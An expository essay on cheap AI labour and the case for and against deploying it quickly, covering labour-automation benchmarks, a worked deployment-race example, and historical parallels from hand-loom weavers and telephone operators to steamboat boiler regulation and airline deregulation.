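# Cheap AI labour: the pressure to deploy it too fast and the case for abundant talent

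## The two arguments and the terms they use

Cheap AI labour is work that AI systems do at a lower cost per task than a person would. The amount available depends mainly on how much computing power the systems' owners can buy. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, calculate, program and plan on request. An agent is a model that works through a long job by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

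Economists, AI researchers and company executives disagree about what happens when AI labour becomes plentiful. Some expect competition to push firms into using it before it is safe, and the sudden supply to overwhelm markets for work and for goods. Others make the abundance case. They argue that the world is shorter of skilled minds than of anything else, so a large new supply of skilled cognitive work would bring gains big enough to justify fast deployment. People made similar arguments about looms, steam boilers and immigrant workers, but AI labour has some properties that none of those had.

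### What sets it apart from earlier machines

A trained AI model is a file, so its owner can run one copy or a hundred thousand. Each extra copy costs chips and electricity but needs no further training, whereas a new accountant takes two decades to bring up and train. A mill owner who wanted twice the cloth had to buy twice the looms, and the looms could only weave. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, describes engineering jobs that run for days under a lead agent, which can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. The copies also need no rest. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds that they never unionise and cost an employer no healthcare or payroll tax.

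They also cover many occupations at once. Tawil describes GDPval, a test that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks took professionals an average of seven hours each. On a subset of 220 tasks, expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as at least as good as the human version 83% of the time.

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes in every firm that uses them, whereas human clerks make different ones. The copies also do not get better at a job with experience, as a clerk does. Tawil cites the commentator Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks that models' inability to keep learning from feedback prevents them from acquiring a lot of tacit knowledge.

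Whether AI labour is cheap depends on the task. Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* reports a trial in which the news site VentureBeat planted five bugs in a real program and gave each of four models three attempts at every bug. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts, at $8.90 per success. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much cheaper Chinese model, succeeded in four, at 25 cents each. For an engineer who costs $150 an hour, $8.90 pays for less than four minutes of work.

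AI's cost advantage can disappear on harder work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a human buy the same amount of improvement. The AI is the better deal below that budget, and the human is the better deal above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the first results, from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The horizons of six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. Total spending can also be very large even when each task is cheap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and the heaviest-using 10% used $23,000 or more.

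### How much work it can do now

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct measure of AI's ability to do paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance jobs. It contains 240 finished projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and input files as the professional. Human evaluators then compare the two results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

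In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. By March 2026 the record was 4.17%, as Tawil notes. Some months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. That agent had stronger scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), so some of the gain may have come from the scaffolding rather than the model. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate of the nearest models in its comparison.

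That figure covers only self-contained computer projects, so it cannot stand for a share of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to show. Nearly three in five projects still fall short, and someone has to identify them. The index's second measure, "autoflation", comes closer to measuring what a buyer saves. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle falls if the buyer picks, for each project, the cheapest version that meets the standard. An agent that could do only the $50 jobs might have a respectable automation rate but hardly any autoflation.

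METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI agent try each task several times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

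METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that progress remained fast and had become harder to measure. The update added tasks that take people far longer, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially. On the original chart, the horizon had doubled every four months.

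METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate every eight-hour workday. The people it timed started the tasks without prior context, as new hires would. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's November tests included some work that a program can't score. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

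Figures from inside AI companies are lower still. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help, up from 23% in March, so they succeed about half the time on tasks of roughly two hours. They succeeded at 79% of the jobs that consisted of monitoring a training run and 25% of those that required writing code to serve models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared such data with estimates that extend METR's chart to current models. It found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, which makes the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. Part of this gap arises because a company's own staff do familiar work much faster than a newcomer would, as METR warned. But Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reached a similar result by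 testing six models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. AI can now do a good deal of well-specified digital work, and the amount is rising fast, but these results suggest that it can't yet do a whole job.

### Substitutes, complements and externalities

AI is a substitute for workers when it lowers the demand for them and a complement when it raises it. The same tool can be either. Tawil gives the example of a shop where four checkout kiosks and one attendant replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises and employment falls, because people do not buy more groceries when the checkout is automatic. He also cites a trial at Procter & Gamble in which single employees with AI matched whole teams without it at product-development problems. This case is harder to classify. The company's developers benefit if it wants many more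 product ideas once they cost less to produce, but it needs fewer developers if it wants only as many ideas as before.

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it, such as factory smoke or the protection a vaccination gives to neighbours. People do too much of what harms others when they don't have to pay for the harm, and too little of what helps others when they aren't paid for the help. Much of the disagreement over AI labour is about whether the harm a firm would do to outsiders by deploying it too fast is larger than the good it would do them but couldn't charge for.

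### The premises of each argument

The worry about haste concerns a deployment race, in which each firm deploys AI sooner than it would if its rivals waited. The argument needs six premises when it also includes the worry about market flooding.

1. AI systems can do, or soon will do, a large share of cognitive work at a lower cost per task than people.
2. The supply of this labour can grow faster than prices, pay and checking can adjust.
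3. A firm that waits while its rivals deploy loses customers or investors to them.
4. A firm that deploys too early bears only part of the cost when something goes wrong.
5. Courts, regulators and insurers act too slowly to put the rest of that cost on the firm.
6. People who lose work to AI find new work too slowly, or on worse terms.

Accidents can happen without mass unemployment, so a reader can reject the sixth premise and still worry about safety. Those whom Tawil calls "the alarmed" rely heavily on that premise. They expect AI to take over most white-collar tasks within about a decade, employers to adopt it quickly, and far fewer jobs to be created than lost. His "patient" camp disputes the first two premises, pointing to AI's weak planning, its unpredictable errors, and the time it takes a firm to reorganise around a new tool. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, staff may still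 have to check all of its work.

The abundance case has premises of its own, numbered on from the others.

7. Skilled cognitive work is scarce, and the scarcity holds back things that people value, such as medical research, legal help and good teaching.
8. AI can do this work well enough for people to rely on it.
9. No other bottleneck, meaning a task that stays scarce and so limits total output, cancels most of the gain.
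10. The gains reach people outside the firms that deploy AI, through lower prices, better services or new jobs.
11. Waiting costs more than the harm it would prevent.

Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a short version of the eighth premise in November 2026, saying that $20 a month now buys access to a model that beats the best human minds in some domains. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the remark in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that model poor at working out what its user wanted. The ninth premise has to hold separately. If a cancer laboratory lacks trial patients even more than it lacks good ideas, having many more ideas will help it little, and economists' growth models differ on how much such limits constrain growth. In support of the tenth premise, Tawil's "excited" camp argues that a richer economy will want more of the work that people prefer to get from people.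 He notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940.

Slow diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention to ordinary use, would weaken both arguments because it would delay both the influx of cheap AI labour and the abundance of talent. The two lists contradict each other only at the last item. Someone can believe both that firms are racing and that the race is worth it.

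### Four different harms

Writers on the subject often run together harms that have different victims and different remedies.

Lower pay is the most familiar harm. When AI substitutes for workers in an occupation, employers need fewer of them, and wages or hiring fall. Employers and customers gain most of what the workers lose, so total income can rise while translators, for example, grow poorer. Taxes, wage insurance and retraining address this loss directly, while a year of product testing helps only by giving people time to move to other work.

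When a firm lays off workers, they spend less, and most of the lost sales are at other firms. Economists call this loss to other firms a demand externality. If every firm ignores it when cutting staff, the result can be over-automation, which means more automation than the firms would choose if they could decide together, and leaves owners worse off too. The harm depends on where the saved wages go, because total demand holds up if the shareholders and customers who receive the money spend it.

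Crowded markets for goods can do damage even if nobody is laid off. When a song, a novel or a job application costs almost nothing to make, buyers get more choice at lower prices, but also more to sort through. They lose out when they can no longer tell careful work from careless work without spending too much time or money. This happens inside firms as well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions agents' work that looked complete but still needed substantial human correction.

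Testing before release can reduce two kinds of harm, accidents and the loss of human oversight. An agent might leak medical records or wipe a company's files. More gradually, a firm may hand over so many decisions to agents that no one on its staff can follow or reverse them. The people harmed may never have dealt with the firm, and their losses are not transferred to anyone else.

### Deploy now or test for a year

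In an invented example, a firm that handles insurance claims can deploy AI agents now or test them for a year first. Deploying now saves the firm 10 million but adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost 400 million, a risk that testing would remove. The firm would bear a quarter of the damage, because many victims would never trace their losses to it. Deploying now would also give its customers faster decisions, worth 15 million to them, which they would lose if the firm waited.

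| Whose account | Gain from deploying now | Expected accident cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 10 million | 5% of 100 million = 5 million | +5 million |
| Society, leaving out the customers' benefit | 10 million | 5% of 400 million = 20 million | −10 million |
| Society, with the customers' benefit | 25 million | 5% of 400 million = 20 million | +5 million |

The firm deploys in every case. If the customers' benefit is zero, this mistake costs society 10 million. If the benefit is 15 million, deploying early is right, though the firm never took the customers into account. The last two rows use the same reasoning and differ in only one number. The result is just as sensitive to the risk. With the customers' benefit included, early deployment benefits society on balance as long as the chance of an accident stays below 6.25%, while the firm goes ahead at anything up to 10%. Two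 people who agree about everything else will therefore give opposite advice if one puts the chance at 5% and the other at 8%.

Competition widens the gap. Suppose waiting would also cost the firm 8 million in profit that would go to a rival. Society loses nothing from that transfer, but the firm will now accept a risk of up to 18%. Formal models of deployment races start from such losses. The table also counts the full 10 million as a gain to society, which is correct only if the claims handlers find other work worth as much. If half of the saving is pay that they cannot replace, society's 5 million disappears.

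Making the firm liable for all 400 million would not fully solve the problem. The firm would compare an expected loss of 20 million with a saving of 10 million and decide to wait, even if its customers stood to gain 15 million from faster deployment. It would go ahead only if it could collect more than 10 million of that gain through higher fees.

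## Machines, wages and slow adoption, 1800 to 1940

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he admitted he had been wrong, in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

### Ricardo's change of mind

His old reasoning began with a stocking maker whose new machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings. Customers want only twice as many, so the owner dismisses some of the workers. He still has the money that used to pay them, and he will spend it on hiring people to make something else, because the desire for comforts and ornaments has no clear limit. Demand for labour stays the same, wages don't fall, and workers gain from cheaper stockings.

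Ricardo came to think that building the machine could use up the money for wages. He imagined an employer with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessities, with which he in effect pays his workers. In a normal year they produce £15,000 worth of necessities, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to live on. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities, of which he consumes £2,000 as usual.

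| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and tools | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Machine | none | £7,500 |
| Fund for paying workers | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Total capital | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Owner's yearly profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Yearly output | £15,000 | £7,500 |

The owner is as rich as before, so he has no reason to mind that he can now pay only 42% of the old wages. Owners live on profit, but workers depend on total output, which a machine can shrink without reducing profit.

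Later economists dropped the assumption that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods saved in advance, but a modern argument reaches a similar conclusion. The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that wages depend on what one more worker would add to output. A machine that takes over workers' tasks can raise average output per worker while lowering what an extra worker adds.

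Ricardo did not want to restrict machinery. He expected cheaper goods to let owners save more and eventually use those savings to hire more people. He also conceded that his argument assumed a machine introduced suddenly and widely, whereas real inventions came gradually and were mostly funded from new savings. And he thought that if a country discouraged machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. This is an early version of the argument that firms that wait lose to rivals that don't, applied to countries.

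Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected much the same argument when the writer John Barton put it to him in 1817. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined its committee on poor relief, which saw ample evidence that many workers could not live on their wages. That August, after two years of protest by weavers, the authorities used force to break up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester. There is no record of when he changed his mind, so their explanation is a plausible guess.

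### The hand-loom weavers

Ricardo's first opinion fitted what had happened in cotton spinning. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. Workers rioted against the spinning machines in 1779 but then gave up, because plentiful, cheap yarn created work in weaving, which families still did at home on hand looms. The machines were a substitute for spinners but a complement to weavers. The economic historian Robert Allen reports in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) that the number of weavers grew from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93% more than they would have if the ratio of their pay to a building labourer's had stayed the same as before.

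Hand-loom weavers' pay then collapsed. In 1806 a weaver earned about 240 old pence (one pound) a week, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. That fell to 99 pence by 1820 and 75 by 1830. A weaving family of six near the Lancashire town of Colne could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, 25 in 1819 and 12 in 1832. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

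The trade took another four decades to disappear. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce these estimates, which are rough but agree with other sources:

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Workers in cotton factories |
|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| 1831 | 240,000 | 187,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | 259,000 |
| 1847 | 53,000 | 277,000 |
| 1856 | 23,000 | 379,000 |
| 1862 | 3,000 | 452,000 |

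Much of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came before power looms were widespread, so the looms are unlikely to have caused all of it. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. Pay had already more than halved when only 11,000 people wove cotton in factories and more than twenty times as many still wove it by hand. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the trade had taken in some 56,000 extra people since 1806. Crowding probably explains a good part of the early fall, and the power loom then kept pay from recovering.

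Weavers could not easily follow the work into the factories. Until the 1820s the factories had few jobs, and their owners preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. At home they had chosen their own hours, and entering the mill meant a loss of status that wage figures don't measure, which the historian E. P. Thompson described as a fall from independent man to servant.

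The power loom spread slowly because it was at first a poor machine. Edmund Cartwright had the idea in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on designs that never made money. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful loom in 1802. It averaged 35 passes of the shuttle a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. But factories could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women to tend it for less than a hand weaver earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also let one weaver and an assistant work two looms.

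Even so, the power loom was profitable only because hand weavers had become expensive. Their high wages hastened its invention, and it later put an end to those wages. Allen calculates that a power loom needed 33 passes a minute to undercut hand weavers at their pay between 1800 and 1817. At their pay before the boom, it would have needed about 70, a speed that looms did not reach until around 1820.

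Cheap labour slows mechanisation. In Ulster, where wages were lower, linen makers kept their hand looms through the 1840s, although the cotton power loom needed only minor changes to weave linen. They began to mechanise in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made workers scarcer. In Lancashire, weavers' falling pay must also have helped hand weaving survive. Power looms took about 30 years, from about 1815 to 1845, to go from producing 5% of British cotton cloth to producing 95%.

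### Engels' pause

Whether British workers as a whole shared the weavers' fate is harder to establish. Allen (2009) estimates in *Engels' pause* that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage (what a wage can buy) by only 12%. Over the next 60 years output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in 1845.

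Allen explains both halves with one model. New technology raised the demand for capital, meaning machines and buildings, faster than owners could supply it. The yearly return on capital therefore rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Labour's share of national income fell from around 60% to around half, while the share of profits doubled. But in the model owners save part of what their property earns, so high profits also paid for more capital. By mid-century the supply of capital had caught up, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

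Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes how far real wages lagged behind output per worker and who gained from the gap. He finds that Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, not 46%, and that newer data give 38%. Real wages rose 18% by Allen's preferred price index. Two rival wage series show rises of 35%, which would close most of the gap, and 46.5%, which would more than close it, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

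He also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate labour's share. A worker's standard of living depends on the prices of what workers buy, such as food. Labour's share of national income depends on the prices of what the country makes, and Britain made a great deal of cotton cloth, which was getting cheaper fast. The share can be written as

(w/p) ÷ (Y/L)

where w is the money wage, p the price of the country's output, Y the amount of that output and L the number of workers. With p measured in this way, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860. Allen's estimate for 1860 is 44.4%. Crafts agrees that profits took a growing share, but he thinks it came from landowners.

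Crafts's correction weakens the argument that this period proves machines enrich owners at workers' expense, but wages still lagged. Even with his figures for output and Allen's for wages, real wages grew about half as fast as output per worker between 1780 and 1840. Machines were not the only cause. Wars and bad harvests made food expensive, and population growth roughly tripled to 1.1% a year, which Crafts estimates would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times. Acemoglu and Johnson report wide agreement that real wages rose steadily only from the mid or late 1830s, when someone who had started work at 15 in 1800 was past 50.

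New machines were slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year over the six decades to 1830.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Electricity followed a similar course a century later. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian David (1990) asked why rapid advances in electronics had brought disappointingly little growth in measured productivity. He saw a precedent in the dynamo, which generates electric current. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s.

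The delay had to do with how steam-powered factories worked. One large engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners built factories several floors high to keep the shafts short. They placed machines according to how much power each needed, even when that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth. If one machine had to run late, the whole system of shafts had to keep turning.

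Many factory owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine with one big motor, and left the shafts where they were. This saved some fuel and changed little else. The larger gain came from giving every machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move to lighter single-storey buildings with room for overhead cranes.

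But the new design required a new building, a new layout and engineers who knew how to plan one. An owner whose old mill still ran at a profit had little reason to scrap it, so the design spread mainly as firms built new plants and old ones wore out. Power also had to get cheaper first. So an early electric factory could have the new technology and get almost none of its benefit. In a longer version of the essay, David (1989) warned that the analogy between electricity and information technology had many limitations if taken very literally.

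### The telephone operators

The best evidence on individual workers comes from American telephone exchanges, where operators connected each call by plugging wires into a board. In 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for women. It employed about 4% of young, white, American-born working women, the group from which AT&T, the dominant telephone company, mostly hired. Mechanical switching let callers dial for themselves. AT&T's engineers recommended it for large cities in 1917, but its regional companies adopted it one exchange at a time. Each changeover took two or three years to prepare and a few minutes to carry out.

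Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the different dates on which cities switched as a natural experiment. They found the dates in company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and compared cities that switched with similar ones that had not yet switched. Some of the differences in timing look almost accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. Most of the analysis covers 2,846 places with up to 100,000 people, where the whole town typically switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940.

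The number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell immediately after a switch, by 50% to 80%. To find out what happened to the women who already had the job, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them from one census to the next, which is difficult because most changed their names when they married. They used family trees that genealogists had put online to trace more than 27,000 operators over ten years, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

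Telephone operators whose city switched were about 9 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later than those whose city had not. For women who had been 26 or older, the difference was 14 points. Some found other jobs with telephone companies, while others, especially older women, stopped working. Those who stayed in work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. These averages understate the loss to women who had wanted to stay, since many young operators would have left to marry anyway. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had jobs a year later, many of them after a spell of unemployment and at lower pay.

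Young women who reached working age after the switch did far better, and were as likely to have jobs as earlier cohorts had been. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about as well, and some went into restaurant work, which paid less. Wages for young women do not seem to have fallen much, though the data are thin. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand.

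### What could break the pattern

Power weaving took about 30 years to displace the hand loom, even though cotton manufacturers competed fiercely. Competition forces a firm to adopt a machine only once the machine is cheaper than what the firm already has. Until then, a manufacturer with a working steam mill or low-paid weavers could wait. AT&T took until 1978 to finish the change to dialling, but this is weaker evidence because the company had little local competition in most cities.

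The weavers and the operators both lost when machines took over their work. The next generation recovered in both Britain and America, but much faster in America, where girls who could no longer become operators found other jobs almost at once because offices were hiring. Britain in the 1820s had no comparable industry to employ its weavers.

AI could shorten the delay that protected earlier workers. It needs new data centres, but a firm can rent AI labour and use it on the computers it already owns, instead of rebuilding a mill. Models also improve in months, while the power loom went from 35 passes a minute in 1802 to about 100 in 1836. That brings AI closer to the sudden, widely used machine that Ricardo supposed for the sake of argument. The "patient" camp that Tawil describes still expects adoption to take decades, because firms must reorganise first.

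The breadth of AI matters at least as much. Tawil summarises an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that earlier machines affected particular sectors and left people clear roles around them, such as loading materials or minding the equipment. AI threatens junior workers in many fields at once. A girl who couldn't find work as a telephone operator in 1930 could learn to type, but the closest alternatives for a young bookkeeper or programmer today are mostly jobs that AI is also learning to do. Feigenbaum and Gross accept that automating telephone switching affected a small share of employment compared with what AI might affect, but add that it eliminated local operators' jobs more abruptly than most occupations now at risk are likely to disappear.

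In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief expected the role of people in production to shrink as the role of horses had when farmers bought tractors. For most of the nineteenth century, new machines had raised the demand for horses. Railways carried goods between towns, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. But tractors and lorries later replaced horses despite this long period of rising demand. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1918 to about 3 million by 1960.

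Ricardo had made the opposite comparison, in which horses replaced people. A farmer with a hundred men might profit by feeding horses the food that had supported fifty of the men. He would produce more, but the fifty would need other work. They might find it in manufacturing or as servants, whereas horses can offer little besides their strength. People can also own shares in the machines and vote for taxes on them. Wages would collapse as demand for horses did only if machines did nearly everything that people are paid to do, for less than it costs a person to live.

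Ricardo saw that possibility too, writing in a letter of 1821 that if machinery could do all the work that labour did, there would be no demand for labour. In his chapter he took comfort that people still had to build and operate the machines. An AI agent that writes software and directs other agents already needs less of that human work than any loom did.

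## Whether competition made new technologies unsafe, 1810s to 2020s

Power looms and electric motors spread slowly because the old equipment still earned money. Steamboats on the Mississippi, Ohio and other western rivers of the United States spread much faster, and their total tonnage grew more than sevenfold between 1825 and 1840. Many small owners competed for passengers and freight, and the boats' boilers sometimes exploded. The boats are therefore an early test of whether competing firms will use a dangerous technology before it is safe.

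### Steamboat boilers

James Watt opposed high-pressure steam until he died in 1819. According to *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), the American inventor Oliver Evans was the first to defy him and opened the way for steamboats on the western rivers. The engines used there were crude but simple, which suited a region where fuel was plentiful while money and skill were scarce, as Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994).

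Most steamboat explosions happened at or near a dock. Captains kept the steam up while passengers and freight came aboard, because raising it again at every stop would have taken time. But the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed iron. Engineers knew that low water was linked to explosions but not why, and some had served apprenticeships of only three months. Separate pumps that worked while the boat was stopped came into wide use only shortly before 1852.

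The historian John G. Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" made these explosions a classic case of unregulated business failing to protect the public. Burke argued that the deaths wore down Americans' belief that an owner's self-interest was enough to keep people safe. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that the explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country between 1816 and 1848.

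Langlois and colleagues dispute Burke's account. They used better records of explosions on the western rivers and divided them by traffic, counting every mile that each passenger or crew member travelled. Multiplying their yearly rates by their traffic estimates gives the approximate number of deaths:

| Period | Deaths from explosions per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 18 | 196 |
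| 1830–39 | 93 | 244 |
| 1840–49 | 84 | 78 |
| 1850–52 | 215 | 118 |
| 1853–60 | 72 | 28 |

Steamboat travellers were much safer in the 1840s than in the 1830s, but traffic had grown so much that nearly as many people died each year. Burke bases his case on the number of deaths, while his critics base theirs on the death rate. Langlois and colleagues point out that, measured by the rate, boiler explosions made steamboats roughly as dangerous as cars were for most of the twentieth century.

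They credit the early improvement mainly to craftsmen learning to make better parts and to changes in ownership. The share of boats with a single owner rose from 19% in 1830 to 27% in 1860, and a single owner had more reason to train and watch the crew than one of six partners did. Government research helped too. Between 1831 and 1836 a federal grant paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up test boilers in a quarry. The tests disproved several popular theories about why boilers burst. No boat owner had much reason to fund experiments that would help every rival equally. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and the findings did not circulate widely until 1849.

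Congress first considered a law after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people in 1824. It passed one in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but set no standard for a sound boiler. Owners paid the inspector $5 per inspection, which was the inspector's only pay for the work. Because boats passed through many districts, owners could look for the most lenient inspector. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, describes a race to the bottom as inspectors competed for the fees.

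The 1838 law also relied on the courts. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence and allowed prosecutors to charge careless crew members with manslaughter. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. In ten years prosecutors brought 18 cases and won nine, and six of the nine convicted defendants had their penalties reduced or cancelled. The Commissioner of Patents heard that the negligence rule had driven respectable owners out of the business and left it to less responsible ones. He hoped insurers would impose stricter standards, but by 1842 they had stopped covering boiler explosions.

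The law of 1852 instead created salaried inspectors, who tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could inspect without notice, refuse a boat its certificate, and revoke an engineer's licence. An owner who disliked a repair order could not get it changed in another district. Eastern shipowners tended to oppose the law, but western owners wanted the government to take over inspection. Owners also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest they may have done so because each owner could save money by hiring an unqualified engineer, and a licence requirement removed that temptation for everyone at once.

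Official figures put deaths at 1,571 in the five years before the law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after. Mashaw warns that the first figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors did. Even if the first figure were halved, it would still be two and a half times the second. Langlois and colleagues instead projected the earlier trend forward, which implied about 130 explosions on the western rivers between 1853 and 1860. Fewer than 50 occurred. They found no detectable effect from the law of 1838.

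Some of the fall after 1852 probably had other causes. Better pumps and glass water gauges arrived at about the same time, and the three years before the law had been unusually bad. But the size and timing of the fall make it likely that inspection saved many lives. Boats had become safer despite competition, but for a generation competition had left many cheap precautions untaken.

### Airlines after 1978

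American airlines offer a test of what happens when competition increases but safety inspection continues. Until 1978, a federal board limited price competition by controlling fares and routes. Congress then ended those controls but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) safety rules.

Flying did not become more dangerous after deregulation. *Airline Safety Debate*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year under regulation and 3.8 afterwards. Yearly passenger deaths fell by 28%. Aircraft and air traffic control had been improving for decades, so these figures cannot show that deregulation made flying safer, but they are evidence against the fear that price competition would quickly make it more dangerous.

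Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked the narrower question of whether airlines have more accidents after a bad financial year. Using records of 35 large carriers from 1957 to 1986, she compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before. The lag matters because accidents are expensive and might themselves cause low profits in the same year. Rose also allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

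An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42 for an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it does not simply reflect better managers at some airlines. She also found no rise in accident risk after 1978.

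The link between higher profits and fewer accidents seemed strongest for small carriers, with no clear effect for large ones. Accidents were too rare to establish that difference, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, small airlines had 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin. At large airlines, higher profits went with slightly more reports. Incident figures are less reliable than accident figures because a careful airline may report more incidents. Rose suggests that large carriers may differ because they can raise money more easily or because the FAA watches them more closely.

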